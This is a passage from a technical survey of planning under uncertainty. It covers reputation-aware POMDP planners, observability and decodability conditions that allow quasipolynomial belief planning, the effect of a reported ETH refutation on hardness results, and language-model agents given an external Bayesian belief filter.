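Images change according to how the agents treat one another. Let $I(h,i,s,a)$ be the impact on $h$, from −1 to 1, of agent $i$ taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $AD(i,s)(a)$ be the estimated probability that $i$ takes that action. The expected total impact between the two is

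$$E(h,i)=\sum_a\Big[\delta\,AD(i,s)(a)\,I(h,i,s,a)+(1-\delta)\,AD(h,s)(a)\,I(i,h,s,a)\Big]$$

The first term measures how well $i$ is likely to treat $h$, the second how well $h$ is likely to treat $i$, and $\delta$ sets the balance. If the old image is $v$, the new one is

$$Img'(h,i)=\begin{cases}v+(1-v)\,E(h,i)&\text{if }E(h,i)\ge 0\\ v+(1+v)\,E(h,i)&\text{if }E(h,i)<0\end{cases}$$

Two impacts of 0.5 raise an image from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. One impact of −0.5 then lowers it to −0.125.

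Rens and colleagues had proposed this rule, with an added learning rate, alongside one that adds up impacts and keeps the total between −1 and 1. They argued that a high image is less sensitive to occasional bad behaviour under the first rule, but their formulas imply the opposite. With a learning rate of 0.5, two impacts of −1 lower an image from 1 to −0.5 under the first rule but only to 0 under the second.

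The choice of $\delta$ can make the two-agent problem worse. At $\delta=\tfrac12$, swapping $h$ and $i$ leaves $E$ unchanged, so two images that start equal stay equal. The planner's own reputation is then a square, so it is never negative, even when the two agents get on badly.

### The epistemic state and its Bellman equation

A RepNet-MDP agent plans over an epistemic state $\theta=(s,AD,Img)$, which consists of the physical state, the estimated action distributions and the images. It predicts the next state using either objective transitions, which are the actual rules of the environment, or subjective transitions, which are the agent's own idea of those rules and depend on its reputation. For example, when a buyer is waiting for a reply to an offer, the chance of reaching the "accepted" state is a function of the buyer's reputation, and a designer has to specify that function. Let $T(h,s,a,s',r_h)$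 stand for whichever kind of transition applies, where $r_h$ is the reputation of the agent that acts.

After the environment moves from $s$ to $s'$, the agent revises its estimates of what each peer does:

$$AD'(h,s)(a)=\frac{T(h,s,a,s',r_h)\,AD(h,s)(a)+\eta}{\sum_{a'}\big(T(h,s,a',s',r_h)\,AD(h,s)(a')+\eta\big)}$$

Without the smoothing constant $\eta$, a single refusal would convince the buyer that the seller will never accept, and no later evidence could change that belief.

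The agent's reward is its perceived impact, the average effect that all the agents, including itself, have on it:

$$PI(s,AD,a)=\frac{1}{|G|}\Big[I(g,g,s,a)+\sum_{h\ne g}\sum_{a'}AD(h,s)(a')\,I(g,h,s,a')\Big]$$

With one decision left, $V_1(\theta)=\max_a PI(s,AD,a)$. With more,

$$V_k(\theta)=\max_a\Big(PI(s,AD,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(g,s,a,s',r_g)\,V_{k-1}(\theta')\Big)$$

where $\theta'=(s',AD',Img')$. In form this is an ordinary Bellman equation, because $\theta$ and $s'$ fully determine $\theta'$. Maoujoud and Rens solve it approximately with an online search from the current epistemic state.

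The sum over next states contains the planner's own action and reputation but not the peers' action distributions, which affect only the reward and the updates. For example, suppose a buyer with two decisions left is waiting for a seller's reply and looks one step ahead. A refusal would have an impact of −0.2 on the buyer. If the seller accepts, the buyer can use the goods on its next move, with an impact of 1. The buyer's reputation is neutral, and the designer has set the chance of acceptance at that reputation to 50%, but the buyer estimates from experience that this seller accepts only 9% of the time.

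| Part of the calculation | RepNet-MDP | Using the 9% estimate throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Expected impact of the reply | ½ × 0.91 × (−0.2) = −0.091 | −0.091 |
| Discounted value of using the goods | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.175 | 0.7 × 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.032 |
| Total | 0.084 | −0.06 |

(The discount factor is 0.7, and each impact is halved because there are two agents.) The RepNet buyer would therefore make the offer, even though it should expect to lose according to its own estimate of the seller. This conflict could not arise in the example of the partner who may refuse, because one number set both the expected reward and the probability of each reply.

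The image update has a similar gap. It uses the current state and the estimated action distributions, but not the action the planner is considering. The planner's image at the next step is therefore the same whichever action it takes. A good deed can improve the image only later, by leading to a different state or by changing the planner's estimate of its own habits.

### Two trading experiments

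Maoujoud and Rens tested the planner on two small trading problems, with a search depth of 3, $\eta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.7$. In the first, agent A could offer to trade with agent B and could do a good deed beforehand to improve its image. B followed a fixed schedule, refusing every offer for the first 20 steps, accepting every offer for the next 60 and refusing every offer for the last 20.

A soon made fewer offers in the first phase, gradually made more in the second, and detected when B went back to refusing. It adapted faster when it used a subjective transition model in which a better reputation made B more likely to accept. With this model, A's falling reputation and its estimate of B lowered the value of an offer at the same time. The designers wrote in the link between reputation and acceptance, and B's schedule did not depend on A's reputation, so the faster adaptation shows only that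 a second signal moving in the same direction helped. Maoujoud and Rens did not compare their planner with any other method.

The second experiment had three agents who could all trade with one another, and three phases of 33 steps.

| Phase | What B and C did | What A preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B refused A's offers, C accepted them | Mostly C |
| 2 | B accepted A's offers, C refused them | Mostly B |
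| 3 | They traded with each other while A only watched; B refused, C accepted | Still B |

In the third phase, B's reputation with A fell and C's rose, yet A still planned to trade with B. Maoujoud and Rens give two reasons. The chance that B will accept A's offer depends on A's reputation and not on B's, and A's estimate of how B responds to its offers changes only when A makes B an offer. They suggest adding B's reputation to the subjective transition model, so that the chance of acceptance depends on both reputations, though this would make the model harder to design.

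A's preference was not clearly a mistake, since B had just accepted its offers and C had just refused them. The problem is that A could not have changed its preference by watching the others, however long it watched. Adding B's reputation to the state would fix that, but the designer would have to decide in advance how well B's treatment of C predicts its treatment of A. An agent with a Bayesian belief over its peers' strategies, as in Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's model, could learn how well it does. If the agent considered it possible that B treats everyone alike, each time B refused C would be evidence about B's next reply to A.

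### An estimate with no record of certainty

The RepNet agent stores an estimate of how likely a peer is to take each action, but not how much evidence supports that estimate. The table compares it with a Bayesian counter that starts with a count of 1 each for "accept" and "refuse", like the counter for the partner who may refuse. The peer has only these two actions, each leads to a different state, and $\eta=0.1$.

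| What the peer has done | RepNet estimate that it will accept | Counter's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 refusal | 0.1 / 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 2 refusals | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 20 refusals | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| 20 refusals, then 1 acceptance | 0.19 / 0.29 = 0.66 | 0.087 |
| 20 refusals, then 2 acceptances | 0.88 | 0.125 |

The RepNet estimate almost reaches its floor after two refusals and does not visibly change over the next 18, but a single acceptance then outweighs all 20 refusals.

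Maoujoud and Rens use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the peer's last action was an acceptance, given the state that followed. Their update formula then uses this as the probability that the peer will accept next time, which is a different quantity and the one the agent needs. When each action leads to a different state, the calculated probability is always 0 or 1. Smoothing moves the result away from 0 and 1 but does not restore the earlier evidence.

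A quick check on any Bayesian update is that the agent should not expect its own estimate to rise or fall on average, because it could then change the estimate now. The counter passes. After 20 refusals it is at 1/22, and the average of its next estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is

$$\tfrac{1}{22}\times\tfrac{2}{23}+\tfrac{21}{22}\times\tfrac{1}{23}=\tfrac{1}{22}$$

After one reply, the RepNet estimate of 0.09 becomes $0.09\times0.66+0.91\times0.09=0.14$ on average, or 0.37 if the planner weights the two replies equally, as in the neutral buyer example. A planner that looks several offers ahead will therefore expect the peer to become more willing, without any evidence.

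Fast forgetting helps when a peer changes its behaviour, as B did in the first experiment. After 20 refusals, the counter would need 20 acceptances to get back to 0.5. But if its old observations lose 10% of their weight at each step, it needs only six, and it still records how much recent evidence it has.

Another fault in the update formula is that, read literally, it applies to every state $s$, including those that could not have led to $s'$. For these states, every $T$ is zero, so only the smoothing terms remain and all actions become equally likely. A buyer's estimate of how a seller answers offers would return to equal probabilities whenever anything else happened. Maoujoud and Rens report that A's estimates stayed the same while it watched B and C trade, so their program probably updated only the state the agents had just left.

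### Earlier planners with beliefs about trust

In *The Advisor-POMDP*, published more than a decade before RepNet, Regan, Cohen and Poupart identified the problem with storing an estimate but not how certain it is. Eight heads in ten tosses and 800 in 1,000 both suggest that a coin lands heads 80% of the time, but the second estimate is much more certain. A buyer that stores only a percentage for a seller cannot tell when it has asked enough people about that seller.

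In their model, the hidden state is each seller's probability of satisfying the buyer. The buyer can purchase from a seller or, at a small cost, ask another buyer, called an advisor, who reports a rating and the number of purchases behind it. In an example with two sellers, each satisfies the buyer 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, and all nine combinations start out equally likely. One advisor rates the sellers 0.5 (from 12 purchases) and 0.9 (from 20), which raises the buyer's belief in the combination of 50% and 90% to 0.42. A second advisor with similar ratings from fewer purchases raises it to 0.79, and the buyer then chooses the second seller. These beliefs are more cautious than those from Regan and colleagues' own formula, which would give the combination more than 0.98 after the first advisor alone.

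Advisors can also be dishonest. Irissappane, Oliehoek and Zhang (2014) addressed this in *A POMDP Based Approach to Optimally Select Sellers in Electronic Marketplaces* with the SALE POMDP, where the buyer is also unsure which advisors to trust and can ask one advisor about another. In their later tests, the buyer's reward is 100 for a good purchase, −100 for a bad one and −10 for each question about a seller. Declining to buy gives 100 if no seller is good and −100 otherwise. With one seller who is equally likely to be good or bad, buying and declining both have an expected reward of 0. Asking an advisor who is right 80% of the time raises the expected reward of the next choice to 60, a net gain of 50, ignoring discounting.

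The SALE POMDP could handle only about ten agents. *A Scalable Framework to Choose Sellers in E-Marketplaces Using POMDPs* (Irissappane, Oliehoek and Zhang, 2016) raised this to a hundred, a problem with $2^{100}$ states and 7,941 actions. The method splits the market into many small, overlapping problems, each with, for example, one seller and four advisors. It combines votes from these problems to choose the next action and uses a shared belief to keep them consistent. This works because questions change only what the buyer believes, not the sellers or advisors. With 100 agents, the method earned up to 72, compared with 65 for the best result from the original approach. POMCP, a general-purpose search method, lost 92 on average with only ten agents.

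These buyers keep a probability distribution over which sellers to trust, but the sellers' qualities are fixed and sellers treat all buyers the same. The models therefore do not represent the buyer's own reputation, which RepNet adds.

*The Trust-based Interactive Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* (Seymour, 2009) considers peers who change, such as an online seller who earns good ratings on cheap items and then takes payment for expensive ones without delivering. It adds trust ratings to an interactive POMDP. Each agent rates itself and its peers, and estimates how each peer rates the others. That makes $n+(n-1)^2$ ratings for $n$ agents, so five agents with two possible levels of trust have about two million combinations. To avoid planning over all of them, Seymour updates the ratings separately and leaves them out of the belief.

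Seymour also argued that including trust in the belief would make agents uncooperative. Suppose cooperating earns 10 with a trustworthy partner and loses 100 with a traitor, while working alone earns 1. An agent that is 90% sure of its partner expects −1 from cooperating, so it works alone. That is the right choice if only one decision is left. With two left, and a partner whose character does not change, the agent should cooperate once to find out:

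$$-1+0.9\times10+0.1\times1=8.1$$

Working alone twice earns 2. The agents in Seymour's example would stop cooperating because they look only one step ahead, not because trust is part of their belief.

Seymour's simulation suggests how much looking ahead matters. Groups of agents defended a base and could cooperate, work alone or betray each other. After each action, an agent might become corrupt or recover. The rival planner, a "trust vector", scored each peer on its last five actions. The table gives average rewards.

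| Planner | Chance of change: 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust ratings, looking 5 steps ahead | 1,667 | 1,112 | 688 |
| Trust ratings, looking 1 step ahead | −57 | 125 | 219 |
| Trust vector | −136 | 74 | 144 |

With a one-step horizon, the trust ratings did only slightly better than the trust vector. Nearly all of the gain came from the longer horizon.

### Learning how to assign reputations

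In all these models, a designer decides how behaviour affects trust. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025) let the agents learn this themselves. They placed 400 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played a social dilemma, such as the prisoner's dilemma, with its four neighbours. Every agent learned one policy for choosing whether to cooperate and another for scoring its neighbours' behaviour.

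An agent's reputation $P$, between 0 and 1, is a running average of the scores it receives:

$$P_t=\alpha P_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\times(\text{average new score})$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, one round of zeros lowers a perfect reputation only to 0.9, so this rule keeps far more of the past than RepNet's. It still does not record how many scores the reputation rests on. The agents also do not plan over beliefs. They learn by trial and error, and the reputations change their rewards. An agent whose game payoff is $r$ receives

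$$r\,\big(\beta+(1-\beta)P\big)$$

For example, if mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 1 and defecting against a cooperator gives 1.3, then among four cooperating neighbours a defector earns 5.2 and a cooperator earns 4. If $\beta=0.5$ and the defector's reputation is 0.1 and the cooperator's is 0.75, roughly the gap that trained agents produced, the defector receives 2.86 and the cooperator 3.5.

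The table shows how many agents cooperated after training in two versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection pays 0 in both.

| Defecting against a cooperator / cooperating against a defector | No reputations | Reputations visible only | Reputations also change rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 / −0.1 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 1.3 / −0.3 | 0% | 0% | 98% |

Seeing reputations was enough to sustain cooperation when the temptation to defect was weak. When it was stronger, cooperation survived only because Ren and colleagues had changed what the agents maximised, so the result is weak evidence about traders whose interests are fixed. Because the reward formula multiplies the payoff, a good reputation increases losses as well as gains. In the second game, a cooperator surrounded by four defectors loses 1.2 with a perfect reputation, but only 0.6 with the worst possible one if $\beta=0.5$.

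## Since 2022: conditions that make planning over beliefs fast

The formula problem used in the PSPACE-completeness proof is hard because the agent's sensors never reveal which clause was drawn at random. In 2022, Golowich and colleagues proved that planning is easier when the sensors always reveal something about the state, however the state moves, provided the agent accepts a slightly suboptimal plan.

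### Sensors that separate beliefs

Their condition is called observability. Any belief about the hidden state predicts how likely each reading is. Observability with constant $\gamma$ requires that when two beliefs $b$ and $b'$ differ, their predictions differ at least $\gamma$ times as much:

$$\sum_o\Big|\sum_s O(o\mid s)\,\big(b(s)-b'(s)\big)\Big|\;\ge\;\gamma\sum_s\big|b(s)-b'(s)\big|$$

Here $O(o\mid s)$ is the probability of reading $o$ in state $s$, regardless of the agent's action. For example, a sensor might report the true state half the time and a uniformly random state otherwise. With $S$ states, belief $b$ predicts reading $s$ with probability $\tfrac12 b(s)+\tfrac1{2S}$. The second term is the same for every belief, so it cancels when two beliefs' predictions are subtracted, and $\gamma$ is exactly 1/2 for any number of states. Golowich and colleagues knew of no earlier planner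 with a good guarantee even for this sensor.

The corridor with a star in cell 3 fails the condition. Its other cells look alike, so a belief that the agent is in cell 1 and a belief that it is in cell 4 lead to the same predicted readings, and $\gamma$ is zero. In general, observability requires at least as many possible readings as states.

It is not enough that every pair of states gives different readings. Suppose a sensor shows one of the symbols A, B, C and D, and each of three clauses has two hidden states:

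| Clause | In its first state the sensor shows | In its second state it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or C | B or D |
| 2 | A or B | C or D |
| 3 | A or D | B or C |

Any two of these six states share at most one symbol. But if the state is chosen randomly from the clause's two states at every step, all four symbols are equally likely under every clause, so the agent learns nothing about which clause it faces. Golowich and colleagues use this method to hide a 3SAT formula in a planning problem, which is why their condition compares whole beliefs.

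### Why the starting belief stops mattering

Imagine two agents that see the same actions and readings and update by Bayes' rule, but start from different beliefs. One starts from the correct belief $b$ and the other from $b'$. We can measure the gap between them by relative entropy, $D(b\,\|\,b')=\sum_s b(s)\log\frac{b(s)}{b'(s)}$. A move of the state cannot widen this gap. A reading narrows it on average by exactly the gap between the two predictions:

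$$E\big[D(\text{after the reading})\big]=D(b\,\|\,b')-D(\text{prediction from }b\,\|\,\text{prediction from }b')$$

A standard inequality and observability together imply that the amount subtracted is at least $\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}$ times the squared distance between the beliefs, again measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

For example, suppose the half-right sensor observes a stationary object in cell 1 of two cells. One agent knows where the object is and the other thinks the cells are equally likely, so the gap is $\log 2=0.693$. The sensor shows the right cell 75% of the time, because its random reports are also right half the time. One reading lowers the expected gap by 0.131, to 0.562, and the inequality guarantees a drop of at least 0.125. The gap narrows only on average, because a misleading reading widens it to 1.386.

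| Readings so far | Average distance between the two beliefs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.024 |

Control theorists call this property filter stability, where a filter is the rule that updates the belief. The distance in the table shrinks roughly exponentially, but the inequality alone does not prove this, because the drop it guarantees shrinks with the square of the distance and becomes tiny once the beliefs are close. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour used a similar argument in 2007 and got a slower rate, too slow for planning.

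Golowich and colleagues solved this problem by tracking the square root of the gap. Either the beliefs are far enough apart for a proportional drop, or the gap varies a lot from reading to reading. Variation lowers the average of a square root. A quantity equally likely to be 1 or 9 averages 5, but its square root averages 2, which is less than $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. So the square root of the gap falls by a constant fraction in both cases, as long as the gap is not large. For large gaps, they used a more complicated measure and a similar argument.

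Their summary gives a bound of $(1-\gamma^4)^t S$ on the average distance after $t$ steps, but the detailed proof gives a much weaker factor of $1-\gamma^4/2^{40}$ per step. For the half-right sensor, that factor halves the bound about every 12 trillion readings. The theorem shows that the decay is exponential, but the table is a better guide to its speed.

### Planning from a short window

If the starting belief soon stops mattering, the planner can pretend that it knew nothing $L$ steps ago. It keeps a window $w$ of the last $L$ actions and readings, starts from a uniform belief and updates it through the window to get an approximate belief $b_w$. Backward induction then runs over windows:

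$$\hat V_k(w)=\max_a\Big(\sum_s b_w(s)R(s,a)+\sum_o P(o\mid a,b_w)\,\hat V_{k-1}(w')\Big)$$

where $w'$ drops the oldest step and adds $(a,o)$.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of $H$ steps, an average distance of $e$ between $b_w$ and the true belief costs the plan at most $2eH^2$. To lose at most $\epsilon$, the planner needs $e=\epsilon/(2H^2)$. Because the distance shrinks exponentially, a window whose length is proportional to $\log(SH/\epsilon)/\gamma^4$ is enough. With $A$ actions and $O$ readings there are $(OA)^L$ windows, so the running time is

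$$H\,(OA)^{C\log(SH/\epsilon)/\gamma^4}$$

for some constant $C$. This is quasipolynomial: if $K$ is the largest of the problem's dimensions, the exponent grows like $\log K$ instead of staying fixed. For $K=1{,}000$, $K^{\log_2 K}$ is about $10^{30}$. A cubic algorithm would need $10^9$ steps and one that takes $2^K$ steps would need $10^{301}$.

We can calculate the window exactly for a simpler half-right sensor, which shows the true state half the time and is otherwise blank. The first non-blank reading makes the two beliefs identical, so the average distance between them after $L$ steps is at most $2\times 2^{-L}$. With a horizon of 100 and an allowed loss of 1, a window of 16 steps is enough. With ten cells and two actions, that leaves about $3\times10^{21}$ windows, which is far fewer than the more than $10^{130}$ complete histories but still too many for this algorithm.

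The guarantee relies on averaging over the observations the agent might receive. A long run of blanks can leave the agent with almost any belief, and Golowich and colleagues give an example in which no set of beliefs of manageable size comes close to every reachable belief. The error bound for point-based value iteration depends on the reachable belief farthest from the set, so it is of little use here. The window planner may be badly wrong after a long run of blanks, but such runs are too rare to lower its average performance much.

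### Guessing the state from one reading

In November 2026 Dobson and colleagues replaced observability with a weaker condition. A sensor is $\rho$-decodable if some rule, possibly randomized, guesses the state correctly from a single reading with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the true state is. For the half-right sensor, guessing whatever it shows gives $\rho$ above 1/2. In the corridor, the agent can guess cell 3 when it sees the star and otherwise pick one of the other three cells at random, so $\rho$ is 1/3, although $\gamma$ is zero.

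A random guess among $S$ states always gives $\rho\ge1/S$, so every POMDP is decodable to some degree. The condition is useful when $\rho$ stays well above zero as the problem grows. In the formula problem with $m$ clauses, $\rho$ is at most $1/m$.

The proof adds a hidden coin toss to the description of each step. The coin lands heads with probability $\rho/2$. If it lands heads, the guess is certainly right. If it lands tails, the reading and the guess follow the remaining probabilities. Dobson and colleagues show that we can always choose those probabilities so that adding the coin doesn't change what the agent sees. The agent never learns how the coin landed, but the coin very likely lands heads at least once over $L$ steps.

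If the agent knew when the last heads came, it could ignore everything earlier. It would start from certainty in the state it guessed at that moment and update through the later readings. It doesn't know, so it keeps a candidate belief $\phi_q$ for each possible number of steps $q$ since the last heads, with a weight $w_q$ for how likely that number is:

$$b(s)=\sum_q w_q\,\phi_q(s)$$

The candidates depend only on the last $L$ steps. Older history matters only through the weights, which the agent can update by Bayes' rule from the old weights and the window. The planner rounds the weights to a grid and runs backward induction over windows and rounded weights.

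Forgetting is not necessary, as one example shows. A robot is in one of two buildings with $n$ rooms each, and it moves at random between rooms without leaving its building. Half the time its sensor shows a symbol that fits one room in each building. Otherwise it gives a weak hint about which building the robot is in. With $n=10{,}000$, the hint is right 50.25% of the time. Two agents who started with different beliefs about the building would still disagree after thousands of readings, so a short window of recent readings cannot replace the old evidence. But an agent that picks one of the two matching rooms at random when the symbol appears is right a quarter of the time overall, so $\rho$ is at least 1/4 however large the buildings are. The weights on guesses in one building add up to the probability that the robot is there, and they preserve the old evidence.

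The window needs $L=\lceil\tfrac2\rho\ln\tfrac{4H^2}{\epsilon}\rceil$ steps. With $\rho=1/2$ and an allowed loss of 1, it needs 43 steps for a horizon of 100 and 80 steps for a horizon of 10,000. These constants are far better than those in the forgetting proof. But with ten cells and two actions, there are still more than $10^{98}$ possible 43-step windows of actions, readings and guesses.

Decodability is also easy to check. The best guessing rule $D(s\mid o)$ solves a linear program, which maximises $\rho$ subject to

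$$\sum_o O(o\mid s)\,D(s\mid o)\ge\rho\quad\text{for every state }s$$

and computers solve linear programs in polynomial time. Computing the best $\gamma$ is NP-hard. To prove this, Dobson and colleagues build a sensor from a network. The states are the network's nodes. Each reading picks a random link and reports one of its two ends: the true state if it is one of them, and otherwise the result of a coin toss. The two beliefs that are hardest to tell apart then correspond to the split of the network that cuts the fewest links relative to the sizes of the two parts. Finding that split is a known NP-hard problem.

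Any sensor with observability constant $\gamma$ is at least $(\gamma^2/9)$-decodable, so the new theorem also covers the 2022 case. Dobson and colleagues report that they got the main proof strategy for a related condition from ChatGPT, then generalised and simplified it.

### What the refuted hypothesis takes away

Golowich and colleagues also argued that quasipolynomial time was necessary, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that 3SAT with $n$ variables takes time at least $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c>0$. They could not prove the problem NP-hard instead, because their own algorithm would then solve every NP problem in quasipolynomial time, which few theorists believe possible.

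ETH is false. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves 3SAT in time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, up to a polynomial factor. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains what this changes. Anthropic published its own algorithm in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The companies' AI models found both results, and both have proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

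| Result | What it assumes | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General POMDP planning has no polynomial-time algorithm, even for approximate plans | P ≠ PSPACE | Stands |
| Team planning has no polynomial-time algorithm | Nothing | Stands |
| Planning stays hard if the sensor separates only pairs of states | ETH in the paper, but P ≠ NP is enough for close approximation | Stands in the weaker form |
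| Observable POMDPs need about $K^{\log K}$ time | ETH | Loses its support |
| Observable and decodable POMDPs have quasipolynomial planners | Nothing | Stands |

The fourth result may still be true because, as Computational Complexity points out, the failure of a hypothesis does not make its consequences false. Dobson and colleagues still state the lower bound "under ETH", a condition that can no longer hold.

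The lower-bound construction turns a formula into many independent trials. Each trial draws a hidden clause at random from the formula's $m$ clauses, and the agent assigns values to all the variables over $\sqrt{n/\gamma}$ steps, a block at a time. At each step the sensor shows the whole state, including the clause, with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise shows a random state. If the sensor never shows the true state during a trial, the agent has no more information than in the 1987 proof, and it fails with probability at least $1/m$ when no assignment satisfies the formula. With 200 variables and $\gamma=1/2$, a trial lasts 20 steps, and the sensor never shows the true state in about one trial in a million. The construction therefore uses about eight quadrillion trials to ensure that the best plan earns 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1/2 if it is not.

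The resulting POMDP has dimensions up to about $K=n^7e^{2\sqrt{\gamma n}}$. For a fixed $\gamma$, $\log K$ therefore grows like $\sqrt n$. A planner that takes $K^{g}$ steps would decide 3SAT in time $2^{O(g\sqrt n)}$:

| Planner for observable POMDPs | What it would imply for 3SAT |
|---|---|
| $K^{c\log K}$, as now | $2^{O(n)}$, nothing new |
| $K^{g}$ with $g$ growing more slowly than $\log K$ | $2^{o(n)}$, which ETH ruled out and which now exists |
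| $K^{c}$, polynomial time | $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$ |

The last row is an inference from the size of the construction, and Golowich and colleagues do not state it. It implies that a polynomial-time planner would still be a major advance on 3SAT. If we ignore constants, the base-2 exponent in OpenAI's running time at $n=2^{64}$ is $0.75n$, or about $1.4\times10^{19}$, while $\sqrt n$ is about $4.3\times10^9$.

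Most of the bound would follow from a weaker hypothesis. If no algorithm solves 3SAT in time $2^{n^{0.99}}$, which the new algorithms do not contradict, the same construction implies that planners need roughly $K^{(\log K)^{0.98}}$ steps. This is also an inference, and the hypothesis behind it has had little scrutiny, which is more of a concern for claims about 3SAT since October 2026.

The refutation has no practical effect on solving formulas or planning problems today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The algorithm also does not speed up planners, because the construction translates 3SAT into planning, not planning into 3SAT.

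### Several agents who share what they see

*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) extended the 2022 result to several agents, who may be teammates or opponents. The observability condition has to hold only for the agents' combined readings. If one drone measures a target's height and another its position on the ground, neither can locate it alone, but together they can.

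They also require the agents to share information, and they prove that finding even approximate equilibria is PSPACE-hard if only one of the two conditions holds. A team that shares everything still faces an ordinary POMDP, whose sensors may be useless. Adding an agent who sees the state but tells the others nothing can satisfy combined observability without making the problem easier, as in the hardness proof for teams.

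Several kinds of sharing are enough:

| What the agents share | What stays private | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, at once | Nothing | Players who see the same readings and moves |
| Everything, one step late | Each agent's newest reading | Power control |
| One agent's readings at once, the other's after $d$ steps, where only the first agent's actions move the state | The second agent's last $d$ readings | Network routing |
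| All readings after $d$ steps, where no one's actions move the state | Each agent's last $d$ readings | Repeated games with incomplete information |

In all of these, the public belief about the state and the private readings does not depend on the strategies the agents have followed. With one-step sharing, for instance, everyone soon sees the reading behind each action, so the action reveals nothing more. Poker and Hanabi lack this property because a player's choice is evidence about cards that stay hidden.

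The planner then uses the common-information approach, in which the agents choose prescriptions that depend on what everyone knows. Planning exactly over the shared history would take exponential time. If every agent remembers its own past, the number of shared histories times the number of private ones is at least $(OA)^{h-1}$ at step $h$, so shrinking one set enlarges the other. Liu and Zhang therefore use sharing to keep the private part small and keep only a recent window of the shared part, as in the single-agent case. The running time is again quasipolynomial, and they give a version that learns the rules from experience, also with quasipolynomial complexity. However, $O$ and $A$ now count joint readings and joint actions, so ten agents with two possible readings and two possible actions each have about a million combinations per step.

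The algorithm finds an approximate Nash equilibrium for teams and for two opponents with exactly opposed interests. In other games it finds a correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through shared random signals. For a team, an equilibrium can be far from the best plan, as in Witsenhausen's problem. Liu and Zhang need further assumptions to find a plan close to the team's optimum. For example, when readings arrive $d$ steps late, the team's reward must be a sum of separate rewards, one for each agent's action.

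## Language-model agents that keep explicit beliefs

Every planner described so far has worked from written rules that specify the possible states, how they change and how reliable the sensors are. An agent built on a language model (a program trained to continue text) usually has no such rules and keeps no belief. At each step it reads a transcript of its task, its past actions and their results, and writes the next action. Since 2025 several groups have tested whether such agents do better with a separate, explicit belief.

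### Transcripts and beliefs

An agent with unlimited computing power can plan equally well from its full transcript or from its belief. It can work out the belief from the transcript, and the sufficiency proof shows that the best plan needs nothing more than the belief.

A language model has to recover the belief from text at every step, if it does so at all, and very different texts can lead to the same belief. In the tiger problem, one growl from the left gives a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and so does a transcript of 41 growls with 21 from the left. An agent that acts on its belief treats the two cases alike, but a language model may not. A long enough transcript also will not fit in the model's input.

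An explicit belief is vulnerable to errors in the rules that produce it, and an agent that sees only the belief cannot check it against the evidence.

### A Bayesian filter outside the model

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) updates the belief outside the language model. A small program stores the transition and observation probabilities and applies Bayes' rule after every step. The language model receives the resulting list of states and probabilities, along with a fixed description of the task, but does not receive its past actions or observations.

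Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that this pair forms a policy on the belief MDP, since the model's choice can depend on the history only through the belief. The theorem would also hold for a model that opened doors at random, so it does not show that the model chooses well, as they acknowledge.

The program does not plan either. Its system prompt tells the model to pick the action with the highest expected immediate reward, which is generally the right rule only for the last decision. The rule works in the tiger problem because an agent following it listens until one side is more than 90% likely, which takes a lead of two growls, and the best long-run plan waits for the same lead. In the second task, the agent attacks a simulated network of six machines, each either vulnerable or hardened. Scanning a machine has an immediate reward of −0.5 and waiting has −0.1, so a model that followed the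 rule exactly would never scan.

Chattopadhayay and Halder ran GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for 40 episodes of each task. In their tiger problem, the agent hears one growl before its first decision, and the episode ends when the agent opens a door.

| What the model sees | Tiger: correct door | Tiger: average return | Tiger: average listens | Network: average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 80% | −12.0 | 0 | −5.4 |
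| Its own written summary | 80% | −12.0 | 0 | 7.9 |
| The filter's belief | 95% | 3.1 | 1.45 | −2.8 |

The tiger result is less of a win than it looks, because the first agent could hardly have done better. It forgets each growl when the next arrives, so listening again cannot make it any surer. Opening a door at once scores −6.5 on average, while listening for all 20 steps scores −12.8 after discounting. Testing transcripts would require a comparison with ReAct, a common design in which the model reads a growing log of its thoughts, actions and observations. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned that comparison but did not run it. Their abstract lists six baselines, ten ablations (tests that remove one component) and a replication on an open model. Their budget covered two of those baselines, three ablations and no replication.

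The results are also noisy. In a second run of 25 episodes, the filter version opened the correct door 84% of the time and averaged −9.2. On the network task, it averaged −2.8 in the first run and 6.1 in the second. The 95% intervals for the three agents overlap on both tasks.

One ablation showed that the model acts on the numbers it receives. When the filter ignored the growls, its belief stayed at 0.5, and the model opened the correct door in one of 25 episodes and was still listening at the end of 23. Neither task tested the other half of the filter, which accounts for changes in the hidden state, because in both tasks that state stays fixed while the agent gathers information.

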